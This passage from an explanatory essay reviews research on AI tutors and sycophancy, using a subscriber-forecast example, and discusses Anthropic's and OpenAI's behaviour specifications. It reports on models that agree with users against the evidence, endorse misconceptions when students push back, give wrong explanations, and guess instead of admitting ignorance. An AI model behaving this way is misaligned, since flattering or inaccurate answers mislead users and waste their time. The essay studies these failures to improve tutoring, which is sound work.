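The physics experiment by Weijers and colleagues had a more encouraging result, and it used a test instead of a belief rating. Students who discussed their mistakes with an AI scored 10.5 points higher on a test taken without the AI than students who discussed the history of physics. Someone who had only become less sure of an old idea would gain little on such a test.

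Weijers and colleagues also tried to discourage deference by telling students to treat the AI as a fellow student who could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. This roughly matched GPT-4o's accuracy on the first test, where it got 59% right when working from written descriptions of the pictures. During the conversations, though, its instructions included the correct answer to each question. Every student read the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

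Students in the control group also found out which questions they had got wrong and wrote down their reasoning, so neither step can account for the 10.5-point gap. But they didn't discuss the right answers. The students who talked to the AI about physics may have gained from learning those answers, from the explanations or from the discussion itself. A third group that saw the correct answers without any conversation would have helped to separate these effects.

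Physics graduate students read all 822 conversations and judged that the AI had explained the key idea clearly in about 55% of them and wrongly in 11%. Yet the students in those conversations did about equally well on the matching test question after a good, poor or wrong explanation. Weijers and colleagues think the discussion may have made students reason for themselves. The correct answer could also have led some students to rethink the problem, even when the explanation was muddled.

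Students don't seem to have been very good at rejecting bad explanations. The AI explained the key idea wrongly in 11% of conversations, and in 6% students accepted a wrong explanation and appeared to learn the idea incorrectly. If all of the 6% fall within the 11%, students accepted more than half of the AI's wrong explanations despite the warning. They rated 91% of the conversations as helpful.

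Higher scores on questions the conversations hadn't covered are still better evidence of understanding than any of the belief ratings, because students had to apply an idea without the AI there to endorse it. But they took the test right after the conversations, and Weijers and colleagues didn't test them again later.

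## Can an AI find the fault in a user's reasoning, and will it say so?

Researchers who test AI tutors often give the AI the right answer or tell it which belief to correct. An ordinary chatbot has only the user's message. It may misread the user's mental model, detect an error but agree with the user anyway, or replace the error with a wrong account of its own. These failures need different remedies. Asking the user a question can prevent a misreading, but it does little good if the AI has found the error and is avoiding disagreement.

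### Why most doubts about a right answer are misplaced

Imran and Bulathwela tested whether AI models could tell when pupils on Eedi had reached a right answer by flawed reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, did best overall. It detected 83.6% of these cases and wrongly flagged 6% of the right answers reached by sound reasoning.

Imran and Bulathwela estimate that at those error rates the model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine detection, because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare. Of 10,000 responses, about 164 would have this flaw, and the model would detect 137 of them. If it also found fault with 6% of the other 9,836 responses, it would raise 590 false alarms, or about 4.3 for each genuine detection.

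That calculation seems to treat all 9,836 as right answers with sound reasoning, although more than a third of Eedi responses were wrong answers. Among right answers alone, flawed reasoning is slightly more common, and there are between two and three false alarms per detection. The table also shows an invented case in which half the people have a misconception.

| Per 10,000 responses | With flawed reasoning | Detected | False alarms | False alarms per detection |
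|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses, as Imran and Bulathwela calculate | 164 | 137 | 590 | 4.3 |
| Right answers only | 265 | 222 | 584 | 2.6 |
| Half have a misconception (invented) | 5,000 | 4,180 | 300 | 0.07 |

The invented case is closer to the manager's because a forecast of 8,000 is wrong, and people who send an AI a wrong forecast are far more likely to have a misconception than pupils who got the answer right. With the same error rates, a model that suspected a misconception would be right 93% of the time in the last row and 28% in the row above.

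Better models will help, but they would have to wrongly flag sound reasoning much less often. Among right answers, the 6% false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.3% to leave one false alarm per detection. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer made it slightly worse overall, perhaps because it reported more faults that weren't there. The 83.6% comes from only 61 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

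When a pupil's answer is right but an AI doubts the reasoning, the AI should usually ask a follow-up question before correcting it. If the pupil reasoned well, the question takes them a few seconds to answer, while a mistaken correction could persuade them to give up a method that works.

An AI also has to identify which misconception a person has. Imran and Bulathwela cite a study of Eedi data by N. Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, in which models became much less accurate at this when they had more misconceptions to choose from.

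### "20% smaller" than what?

An AI could misread the manager even if it had every figure. If the 300 cancellations were 3% of customers, as in the earlier transfer problem, instead of a fixed number, the manager's message would be the same, but growth would eventually stop once as many people left as joined. If N is the number of customers and S is monthly sign-ups, that happens when 0.03 × N = S, or N = S/0.03.

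With 400 sign-ups a month, the base approaches 13,333, which is exactly 20% below the 16,667 it would have approached with 500.

| Time from now | Base with 400 sign-ups | Base with 500 sign-ups | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11,020 | 12,041 | 8.5% |
| 3 years | 12,220 | 14,440 | 15.4% |
| 5 years | 12,797 | 15,595 | 17.9% |
| Eventually | 13,333 | 16,667 | 20% |

A manager who writes that a 20% fall in sign-ups will leave the firm with a base 20% smaller may be right if they mean smaller than it would otherwise have been, but is wrong if they mean smaller than today. An AI that replied "That's wrong, the base will grow" would be correct about the growth but would dismiss a true statement about the eventual shortfall.

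The manager in the original example gave a figure of 8,000, so at least part of that argument is wrong, but the message doesn't show which part. The manager may think that a total rises and falls with its inflow, or may have understood the 20% shortfall but subtracted it from today's 10,000 instead of the 16,667 the firm would have reached. Explaining that people leave as well as join would help a manager who made the first mistake, but one who made the second would already know it. Asking "Do you mean 20% smaller than now, or than it would have been?" would show which mistake the manager made.

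The AI's own forecast of 11,200 customers after a year also assumes that cancellations will stay at 300. If they are instead 3% of customers, the forecast is only 180 customers too high, and the AI could reasonably state its assumption and move on. Over five years, the fixed figure gives 16,000 customers and the 3% rate about 12,800, so for a five-year plan it would be worth asking first whether cancellations have been rising with the number of customers.

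More capable models may not be better at working out what a person means. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this complaint in November 2026 about GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, not a measurement, but a model can certainly solve a problem and still misunderstand the person who posed it.

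### What happens when a chatbot detects the error and agrees?

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. One likely cause is that companies train chatbots partly on how people rate the chatbots' replies, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied how a chatbot's sycophancy affects people's work in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They recruited 24 students who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs that made poor predictions, one about people's incomes and one about wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

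Both chatbots had the same information about the student's mistakes. Given the planted errors, an AI model inferred what the student had misunderstood and passed this to a second model, which wrote the reply. In the sycophantic version, the second model was instructed to support the student's ideas. So when a student asked how to fix a problem the program didn't have, that chatbot often helped them try to fix it.

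Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain too small to distinguish from none. One student asked about a fault that wasn't there, received irrelevant code, and spent several more messages trying to get it to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

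Students also rated how sure they were that twelve statements about each program were true. Those who used the less sycophantic chatbot became surer of true statements and less sure of false ones, while the sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect. But the number of statements students judged correctly did not reliably differ between the chatbots. So the direct evidence that sycophancy changed students' mental models is weaker than the evidence that it wasted their time.

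Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed other differences, such as formatting or tone. Students rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, but recognised that the less sycophantic one had suggested more alternatives. One student blamed their poor results on their own uninformed questions.

Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot sycophantic and encouraged students to share their own theories with it, so the experiment shows what strong sycophancy can do, not how common it is. In an earlier trial run, people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", and the two chatbots behaved much alike. A chatbot can agree with a mistaken theory only if the user reveals one. A manager who asks "What will happen to the base?" instead of writing out the 20% argument is less likely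 to get false agreement, but the AI is also less likely to find the misconception.

Correction doesn't always work either. Another student believed that a program couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't apply elsewhere) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later called the chatbot unreliable for giving it.

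### Do AI tutors hold firm when a student objects?

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. A scripted student stated a misconception from one of six subjects, such as physics or economics. After the tutor replied, the student pushed back by using advanced jargon that didn't fit the problem, by citing notes or a teacher, or by pleading not to be told they were wrong. The table shows how often the tutor's next reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

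| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both tutors gave way in about 14% of conversations overall, but to different kinds of pressure. The student's confidence when stating the misconception made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave way. Claude's rate of giving in to jargon was highest, at 27%, when the student sounded least sure.

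The 14% could well be too low. The same two models marked the replies, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophantic replies among its own. Kasneci and Kasneci then read the 530 replies the markers disagreed on and judged 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both markers had passed, and overturned ten. If a tenth of all the replies that both markers passed were sycophantic, the true rate would be about 23%.

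Marking is difficult because a gentle correction can look a lot like accepting the mistake. Some teachers would also defend a gentle approach, since blunt criticism can discourage a learner and a tutor may have good reason to follow the conventions of the student's course. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this. They have no objection to warmth or caution as long as the reply corrects the misconception.

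Their design has two gaps. They scored only the reply after the student pushed back, so some tutors may never have had a correct answer to abandon. The students also never just repeated themselves, so the results can't show whether citing a teacher works better than repetition.

### Models give way when they can't check

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did test plain repetition, and it got AI models to agree at least as often as any other tactic they tried. They asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user insist three times on a wrong answer or a particular opinion. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up agreeing in 15.0% of conversations when the user only repeated the claim, 12.9% when the user added a bad argument, such as an appeal to authority, and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal.

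The difficulty of checking the claim mattered much more. Some of the questions were logic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. Yang and colleagues calculated how many clues a model would have to combine to disprove the user's answer.

| What the user insisted on | Models that agreed by the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
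| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

These figures leave out conversations in which the model had agreed before the user pushed.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model normally solved each of the harder puzzles without pressure from a user. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually got wrong. Most of this yielding therefore looks more like deference than flattery, because the model had no dependable answer and the user sounded certain.

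Two of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried again with as much reasoning as their makers allow. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the harder puzzles rose from 24% to 98%, and neither model gave way on any puzzle or set of equations. Claude ran out of space on some of the largest problems, so Yang and colleagues had to leave those out.

A current model that works through the manager's claim, which takes one subtraction to check, should therefore seldom be talked out of the correct answer. But in Yang and colleagues' study, the user always asked the question first and suggested an answer later, when the model had already given its own. The manager names 8,000 in the first message. An AI could guard against being swayed by that number by working out its own figure from the 400 and the 300 before it considers the manager's.

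The 77% for personal choices suggests a different danger, that an AI could correct the forecast and then approve of cutting the support team, even though the forecast was the only reason for the cut. The choices in the experiment were about people's wellbeing, so the figure may not apply to budgets, but a decision has no established correct answer to keep the AI from simply agreeing with the user.

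Once an AI has worked out that the manager is wrong, it should say so, even if it also asks questions. Asking "What makes you think it will shrink?" may be a good way to teach, but it can also let the AI politely avoid disagreeing. Ross and colleagues' neutral chatbot, which wasn't instructed to object, left some people more confident in their misconceptions.

An AI also shouldn't sound less certain just because the manager objects. If the manager says "I'm sure it's 8,000" or "our finance director agrees with me", the AI has learned nothing about customers, although it could ask how the finance director got the figure. But if the manager says that cancellations have just risen to 450, the AI should change its answer, because the base really will shrink by 50 customers a month. When an AI can't solve a problem, it should admit that instead of adopting the user's answer.

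### A right answer with a wrong explanation

An AI can be willing to correct people and still teach them something false. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 160 people learned to tell three styles of architecture apart: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. They classified twelve buildings, most of them with help from GPT-4o, and then six more alone. The AI's answers were right, but one group saw explanations that didn't match them, such as a description of Art Deco features beside a building correctly labelled Art Nouveau. At the end, everyone described the styles in their own words, and an AI marked the descriptions.

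| Help with the first twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations later classified about 9 percentage points fewer buildings correctly than people who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this significant, but their p-value is .085, so by the usual standard the gap could be due to chance. The people who saw wrong explanations still did 12 points better than those who had no AI, presumably because they could learn from the correct labels. If the wrong explanations did harm, they only reduced how much people gained from the AI.

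The descriptions give a clearer sign of damage. On them, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nearly 8 points lower than people who had seen only answers (p = .046), although both groups classified buildings about equally well. People who had seen wrong explanations could often name the style but were worse at saying what distinguished it. Imran and Bulathwela's models struggled to detect the same combination of right answers and faulty reasons in pupils.

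The harm might be greater outside the experiment, where few people who ask a chatbot for help have a reliable account to check it against. Everyone in the experiment had read a correct description of each style at the start and could look at it again during practice. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that explanations of mathematics problems helped people learn even when the final answer was wrong, perhaps because someone can learn a sound method from a solution that contains a slip. If so, an error in the mechanism should do more harm than an error in the arithmetic, though neither experiment compared the two.

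Suppose an AI told the manager, "The base will keep growing for now, because it takes a while for a fall in sign-ups to affect the total." The forecast is right but the explanation is wrong, because the fall slows growth from the first month. A manager who believed the explanation would see the base grow all year, as the AI predicted, and still expect it to shrink.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

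An AI is more likely to mislead people if it guesses when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of topics. A model's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions it answered wrongly as a share of all those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

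The 59% rate covers only the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't know the answer to, so it doesn't mean that Astra gets 59% of its facts wrong. Astra knew more of the answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The other guesses on 4% of them and gives one or two wrong answers, which is less than 3% of the answers it gives. A user who saw only confident replies would find the first model more helpful, because it answers more questions.

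These tests measure memory, but the manager's question mostly needs reasoning from figures in the message. Guessing becomes a problem when a figure is missing. If the manager had mentioned only the 10,000 customers and the fall in sign-ups, the AI would have needed a cancellation rate and might have supplied one that sounded typical for the industry. At 5% a month, the base would shrink towards 8,000, as in the earlier example of a firm where the manager's rule works. The AI would have had the mechanism right, but its invented rate would have led it to confirm the manager's wrong forecast exactly.

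Asking "How many customers cancel each month?" would prevent that mistake. If the manager doesn't know, the AI can still explain that the customer base will grow if fewer than 400 customers cancel each month and shrink if more do.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help the manager decide which part of a reply to check. The AI can be certain that the base changes by the number joining minus the number leaving, but not that cancellations will stay at 300. The manager has the firm's records and is better placed to check that figure.

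## When is giving the answer enough?

Someone who asks an AI to check a forecast usually wants a correct forecast. A manager who reads that the customer base will grow to about 11,200 can fix the plan and move on. Teaching takes longer, and people rely on many answers they couldn't derive.

### The case for just answering

The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic argument for this kind of trust in 1985. Nobody can gather and check the evidence for more than a small fraction of their beliefs, so it is often more rational to accept an expert's conclusion than to work one out alone. Experts rely on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

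Time is another reason to give only the answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened the time one of its models spent thinking, after observing that users preferred faster responses. People who dislike waiting for an answer may not want to answer several minutes of questions first. A lesson can also be more trouble than the mistake it prevents, as a lesson on the miles-per-gallon illusion probably would be for most car buyers.

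Teaching that nobody asked for can be condescending too. Some managers who send the 20% argument know how totals change but wrote it in a hurry. Asking them how many customers are left after 400 join and 300 leave would be treating them like schoolchildren.

An adult who asks for an answer has chosen not to spend time working it out, and an AI that withholds the answer overrides that choice. Clients would be right to complain if an accountant refused to tell them what tax they owed until they had worked it out themselves, even though they might learn something from doing so.

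### Should an expert's judgement replace your own?

Even if people should trust experts, they still have to decide what to do with their own reasons for a belief. Linda Zagzebski holds that a genuine authority's judgement should replace those reasons. Defenders of "total evidence" views, such as Katherine Dormandy and Jennifer Lackey, think people should weigh an authority's judgement heavily, but together with what they already know.

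The main argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose the manager and an AI each predict whether business metrics will rise or fall. The AI is right 95% of the time and the manager 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Manager right | Manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 57% | 38% |
| AI wrong | 3% | 2% |

The manager and the AI disagree in 41% of cases, and the AI is right in 38 of every 41 disagreements. A manager who always follows the AI will be right 95% of the time, but that falls to 86% if they follow their own judgement in a random quarter of the disagreements.

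People can choose when to overrule the AI. A manager who has just heard that a large group of customers is about to cancel knows something the AI doesn't, and can overrule it in that case alone. In this example, before considering this news, the odds that the manager is right in a disagreement are 3 to 38. Overruling the AI becomes the better bet only if the manager's reason is at least 13 times as likely to come up when the manager is right as when the AI is. News of mass cancellations might meet that standard, but feeling sure of the 20% argument wouldn't, because the manager feels just as sure when the argument is wrong.

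Lange applies this dispute to AI and sides with the total-evidence view. Human experts sometimes overlook a fact that a layperson knows, and Lange thinks users are especially likely to assume that an AI with an excellent record has already considered their reasons. An AI may also give no sign that it is unsure, whereas a doctor might hesitate. If a system returns only a verdict, people who drop their own reasons have no others to replace them. This last worry applies more to a medical system that returns a bare diagnosis than to a chatbot that can explain its forecast.

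Lange's rule is that people should defer to an AI that is a recognised authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

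An objection from the finance director would meet the third condition only if the director were about as reliable as the AI on this kind of question. News that cancellations have risen would meet the fourth.

The rule is closer to replacement than the name "total evidence" suggests, because a user who finds none of these conditions defers. Lange also thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, because their makers would have to show sustained accuracy in a particular field and give users ways to notice problems. A current chatbot can subtract 300 from 400, but it may have no track record of predicting one firm's cancellations.

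Lange argues that watching for these conditions would keep people using their own skills. However, people need some skill to watch for them, and the manager would miss any mistake that they and the AI both made.

The dispute is mostly about how to arrive at true beliefs. Lange uses a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which someone is an authority relative to a particular goal. An AI can be an excellent authority for a manager whose goal is to get the right figure. But if the manager's goal is to understand why the figure is right, replacing their own reasons with the AI's answer won't give them that understanding, however reliable the AI is.

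### Why not ask the AI again next time?

A manager with an AI on their phone may not seem to need understanding, because the AI can make another forecast in seconds if sign-ups change next quarter.

That works only if the manager thinks to ask. A misconception is often harder to notice than a missing fact, because the person already has an answer. The manager may have asked this time because the plan was important, and could easily apply the 20% rule to a smaller decision without checking.

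The manager also has to know which figures to provide. An AI can't forecast the number of subscribers from sign-ups alone, and a manager who thinks the total follows sign-ups has no reason to mention cancellations. A good AI would ask for the missing figure, but a spreadsheet or a colleague with the same misconception wouldn't.

The AI's mistakes are also harder to catch. A manager who doesn't understand totals has to rely on the AI's general record and can't tell from it which answers are wrong. People who regularly take answers from an AI may get less practice at reasoning without one.

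The manager may have to defend the forecast too. A finance director who sees that sign-ups are down 20% will ask why the plan predicts growth. "The AI worked it out" gives the director nothing to check, but after reading one sentence of explanation the manager could answer, "We gain 400 a month and lose 300." If the director then asks what happens if cancellations reach 420, a manager who has only memorised that sentence may not be able to answer.

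These are good reasons for wanting people to understand, but they don't all justify withholding an answer. An explanation given with the answer could also help the manager ask better questions and face the finance director.

### Three people who send the same message

If the message comes from someone who needs a figure for a meeting in five minutes, the answer is enough. With Socratic tutoring, this person could reach the meeting without a forecast. The AI should add only that 11,200 assumes cancellations stay at 300 a month, because the person may know that they won't.

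Now suppose the user makes forecasts like this every month. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people in the Socratic group practised 6.5 minutes longer than people who saw only correct answers, and solved 13 percentage points more of the harder problems. If an hour of the forecaster's time is worth $60, the extra practice costs $6.50. If, as a rough estimate, it raises the chance that each later forecast is right by the same 13 percentage points, and each wrong forecast costs L dollars, the practice pays for itself over n forecasts when 0.13 × n × L is greater than 6.50.

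| Later forecasts made without AI | Cost per wrong forecast at which practice pays, if it adds 13 points | The same, if it adds only 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 1 | $50 | $650 |
| 12 | About $4 | About $54 |

The 13-point gain may be far too high, since Asher and colleagues tested people straight after practice, on equations about fences. But a forecaster who makes 12 forecasts a year would benefit even if nearly all of that gain disappeared, because a bad forecast can easily cost a firm more than $54. The benefit would be smaller if the forecaster checked every forecast with an AI, and zero if they already understood the mechanism.

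The last person is a student working through an exercise. The firm is imaginary, so the number of customers matters only as a sign of what the student can do. An answer that replaces the student's attempt defeats the purpose of the exercise. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse on an exam than students who had never had it. But a student who has already worked out 11,200 and wants to check it needs only a "yes".

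All three users could send the same words. An AI can sometimes use earlier messages or the product they are using to tell them apart. Otherwise it has to choose a default, and the company that trains it strongly influences that choice.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses it in training, although the models don't always live up to it. Askell and colleagues say that Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, but they accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code might not want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it would be bad for them.

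This standard works well for two of the three people. Someone with five minutes to spare would endorse relying on the AI, and a student who has said an exam is coming would probably not. The monthly forecaster is a harder case because they might be happy to leave forecasting to an AI for good, or might be embarrassed to learn they had misunderstood their own customer base for years.

The forecaster can reflect on that choice only if they know there is something to learn. Someone who reads only "No, the base will grow to 11,200" may assume they made a slip and not realize that they have the wrong mechanism in mind. So the standard gives an AI a reason to mention the misconception even when it has no reason to give a lesson.

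Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that when a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. They also say that people generally see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and support for a person's growth as a sign of real care. Pointing out a mistake and leaving the next step to the user is one way to support growth without being paternalistic or moralising.

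### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific about correcting people. The October 2025 version covered several parts of the manager's case, and an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

On sycophancy, OpenAI says that the way a user phrases an objective question shouldn't change the facts in the reply. A model may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but shouldn't change its position just to agree. The manager should therefore get the same forecast whether they ask "What will happen to the base?" or say it will fall to 8,000.

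OpenAI tells its models to assume by default that users want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth. If a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals, the model should note the problem briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision. That supports a short correction for all three people, but not a compulsory lesson.

OpenAI gives a programming example in which a user asks for type labels, which mark the kind of data each part of a program handles. The program is supposed to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts by assuming that number is zero. It wrongly returns 0 for 3, 5 and 8, but correctly returns −2 for −2, 5 and 8. Like the manager's rule, the program uses a faulty method that sometimes gives the right answer.

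In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the faulty line in place, and tell the user about the possible bug and how to fix it. If a developer has asked for only code to feed into another program, the model should add the labels without comment.

OpenAI explains that a user has to be explicit to override a "user-level" instruction, but context alone can override a "guideline". The rule against sycophancy is at the user level, and the advice to point out problems is a guideline. OpenAI says it makes as many instructions as possible guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A manager who writes "Just the number please, I'm about to present" can therefore expect to get just the number, but it should still be the correct one, 11,200 rather than 8,000.

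OpenAI's models are also supposed to correct people without trying to persuade them. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model replies that scientists disagree with the user, adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone, and drops the subject. This respects the user, but it could leave a misconception uncorrected if the model never gave its reasons. In *Just the facts*, evidence alone weakened conspiracy beliefs, so an AI can probably follow OpenAI's rule and still correct the user usefully, as long as it mentions the 300 cancellations before it drops the subject.

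Models can behave very differently from how their companies ask them to. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

### Letting people choose to be taught

A company can let users choose between an answer and a lesson instead of guessing which they want. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode in ChatGPT that guides people through a problem with questions and hints. Anthropic and Google released similar modes for Claude and Gemini. People who want an answer can leave the mode off.

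Students can turn a study mode off when it is most useful. A student stuck on a problem at midnight may sincerely want to learn the subject and still want the answer more. Trials of other tools suggest this is a serious problem. Pupils seldom turned to Khanmigo after making mistakes, and most participants given AI in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments said they had used it mainly to get answers. But neither trial tested a study mode, and people who deliberately turn one on may be more willing to work.

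OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could learn a lot from their own records, such as how often people switch off a study mode mid-problem. But those figures wouldn't show whether the modes improve learning, because keen students are more likely to use them. A fair test would offer the mode to randomly chosen students, then compare all students' results on an unaided test, including those who ignored the offer.

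A school can also make the choice for its students. Askell and colleagues allow organisations that build products with Claude to change its default behaviour and to stop users from changing it back. A school could therefore offer a tutor that always asks for an attempt before giving the answer. This overrides what a student wants in the moment, but students and parents generally expect a school to do some of that. A firm would find it much harder to justify imposing the same tutor on its managers.

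Study modes don't help a manager who thinks they are asking an AI to check some arithmetic, because they won't turn one on if they don't know there is anything to learn.

### Answer first, then the faulty step

An AI could instead give everyone the answer, name the faulty step in a sentence, and explain more only to those who ask. For example, it could reply to the manager: "The base will grow, to about 11,200 in a year if cancellations stay at 300 a month. Sign-ups are down 20%, but they still exceed cancellations by 100 a month."

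Someone with five minutes can stop after the first sentence. The second takes a few seconds to read and gives someone who makes forecasts every month a chance to notice that the old rule left something out. OpenAI has already pushed its models towards the first half of this approach. According to its release notes, a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to put the most important information at the start of a reply more reliably.

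Several findings support the extra sentence indirectly. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check, and the manager can check this answer against figures already in the message. The sentence also deals with the fourth of Lange's conditions, because the manager no longer has to wonder whether the AI considered the fall in sign-ups when the AI explains what the fall does and doesn't show. Explanations also often work better after people have tried a problem, as the manager has.

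The closest direct test is discouraging, because comments on people's own mistakes had no clear benefit in Asher and colleagues' experiment.

But people in that experiment could compare their equation with the correct one, whereas someone who forecast 8,000 and then sees 11,200 can't tell from the numbers what went wrong. A sentence about the faulty step might therefore help the manager more than it helped people learning about fences. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because everyone who got comments on their own mistake also got the general explanation.

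Putting the answer first may also discourage people from thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped admitting ignorance when an AI's advice appeared automatically. A manager who sees 11,200 at the top of the reply may copy it without reading further. The AI could put the reason first, but people in a hurry would probably still skip to the number.

Offering further help also has problems. People who overestimate their understanding are unlikely to ask for more, and a short explanation could make them more confident without making them better at forecasting. Offers can also become irritating. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" at the end of replies. A specific question, such as "Are cancellations likely to rise as the base grows?", might be more useful. It could improve the forecast, and it draws attention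 to the part of the mechanism the manager left out.

A fair test of the compromise would randomly assign people who make the manager's mistake to receive the answer alone, the answer plus a sentence identifying the faulty step, or a Socratic conversation. A week later, they would forecast without the AI the customer base of a firm that loses 3% of its customers each month. Researchers would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD between two groups. If the extra sentence helped by only 0.06 SD, about as much as AI help did in the NUMI trial, they would need roughly 4,400 per group. A benefit that small could still be worth having, because the sentence takes only a few seconds to read.
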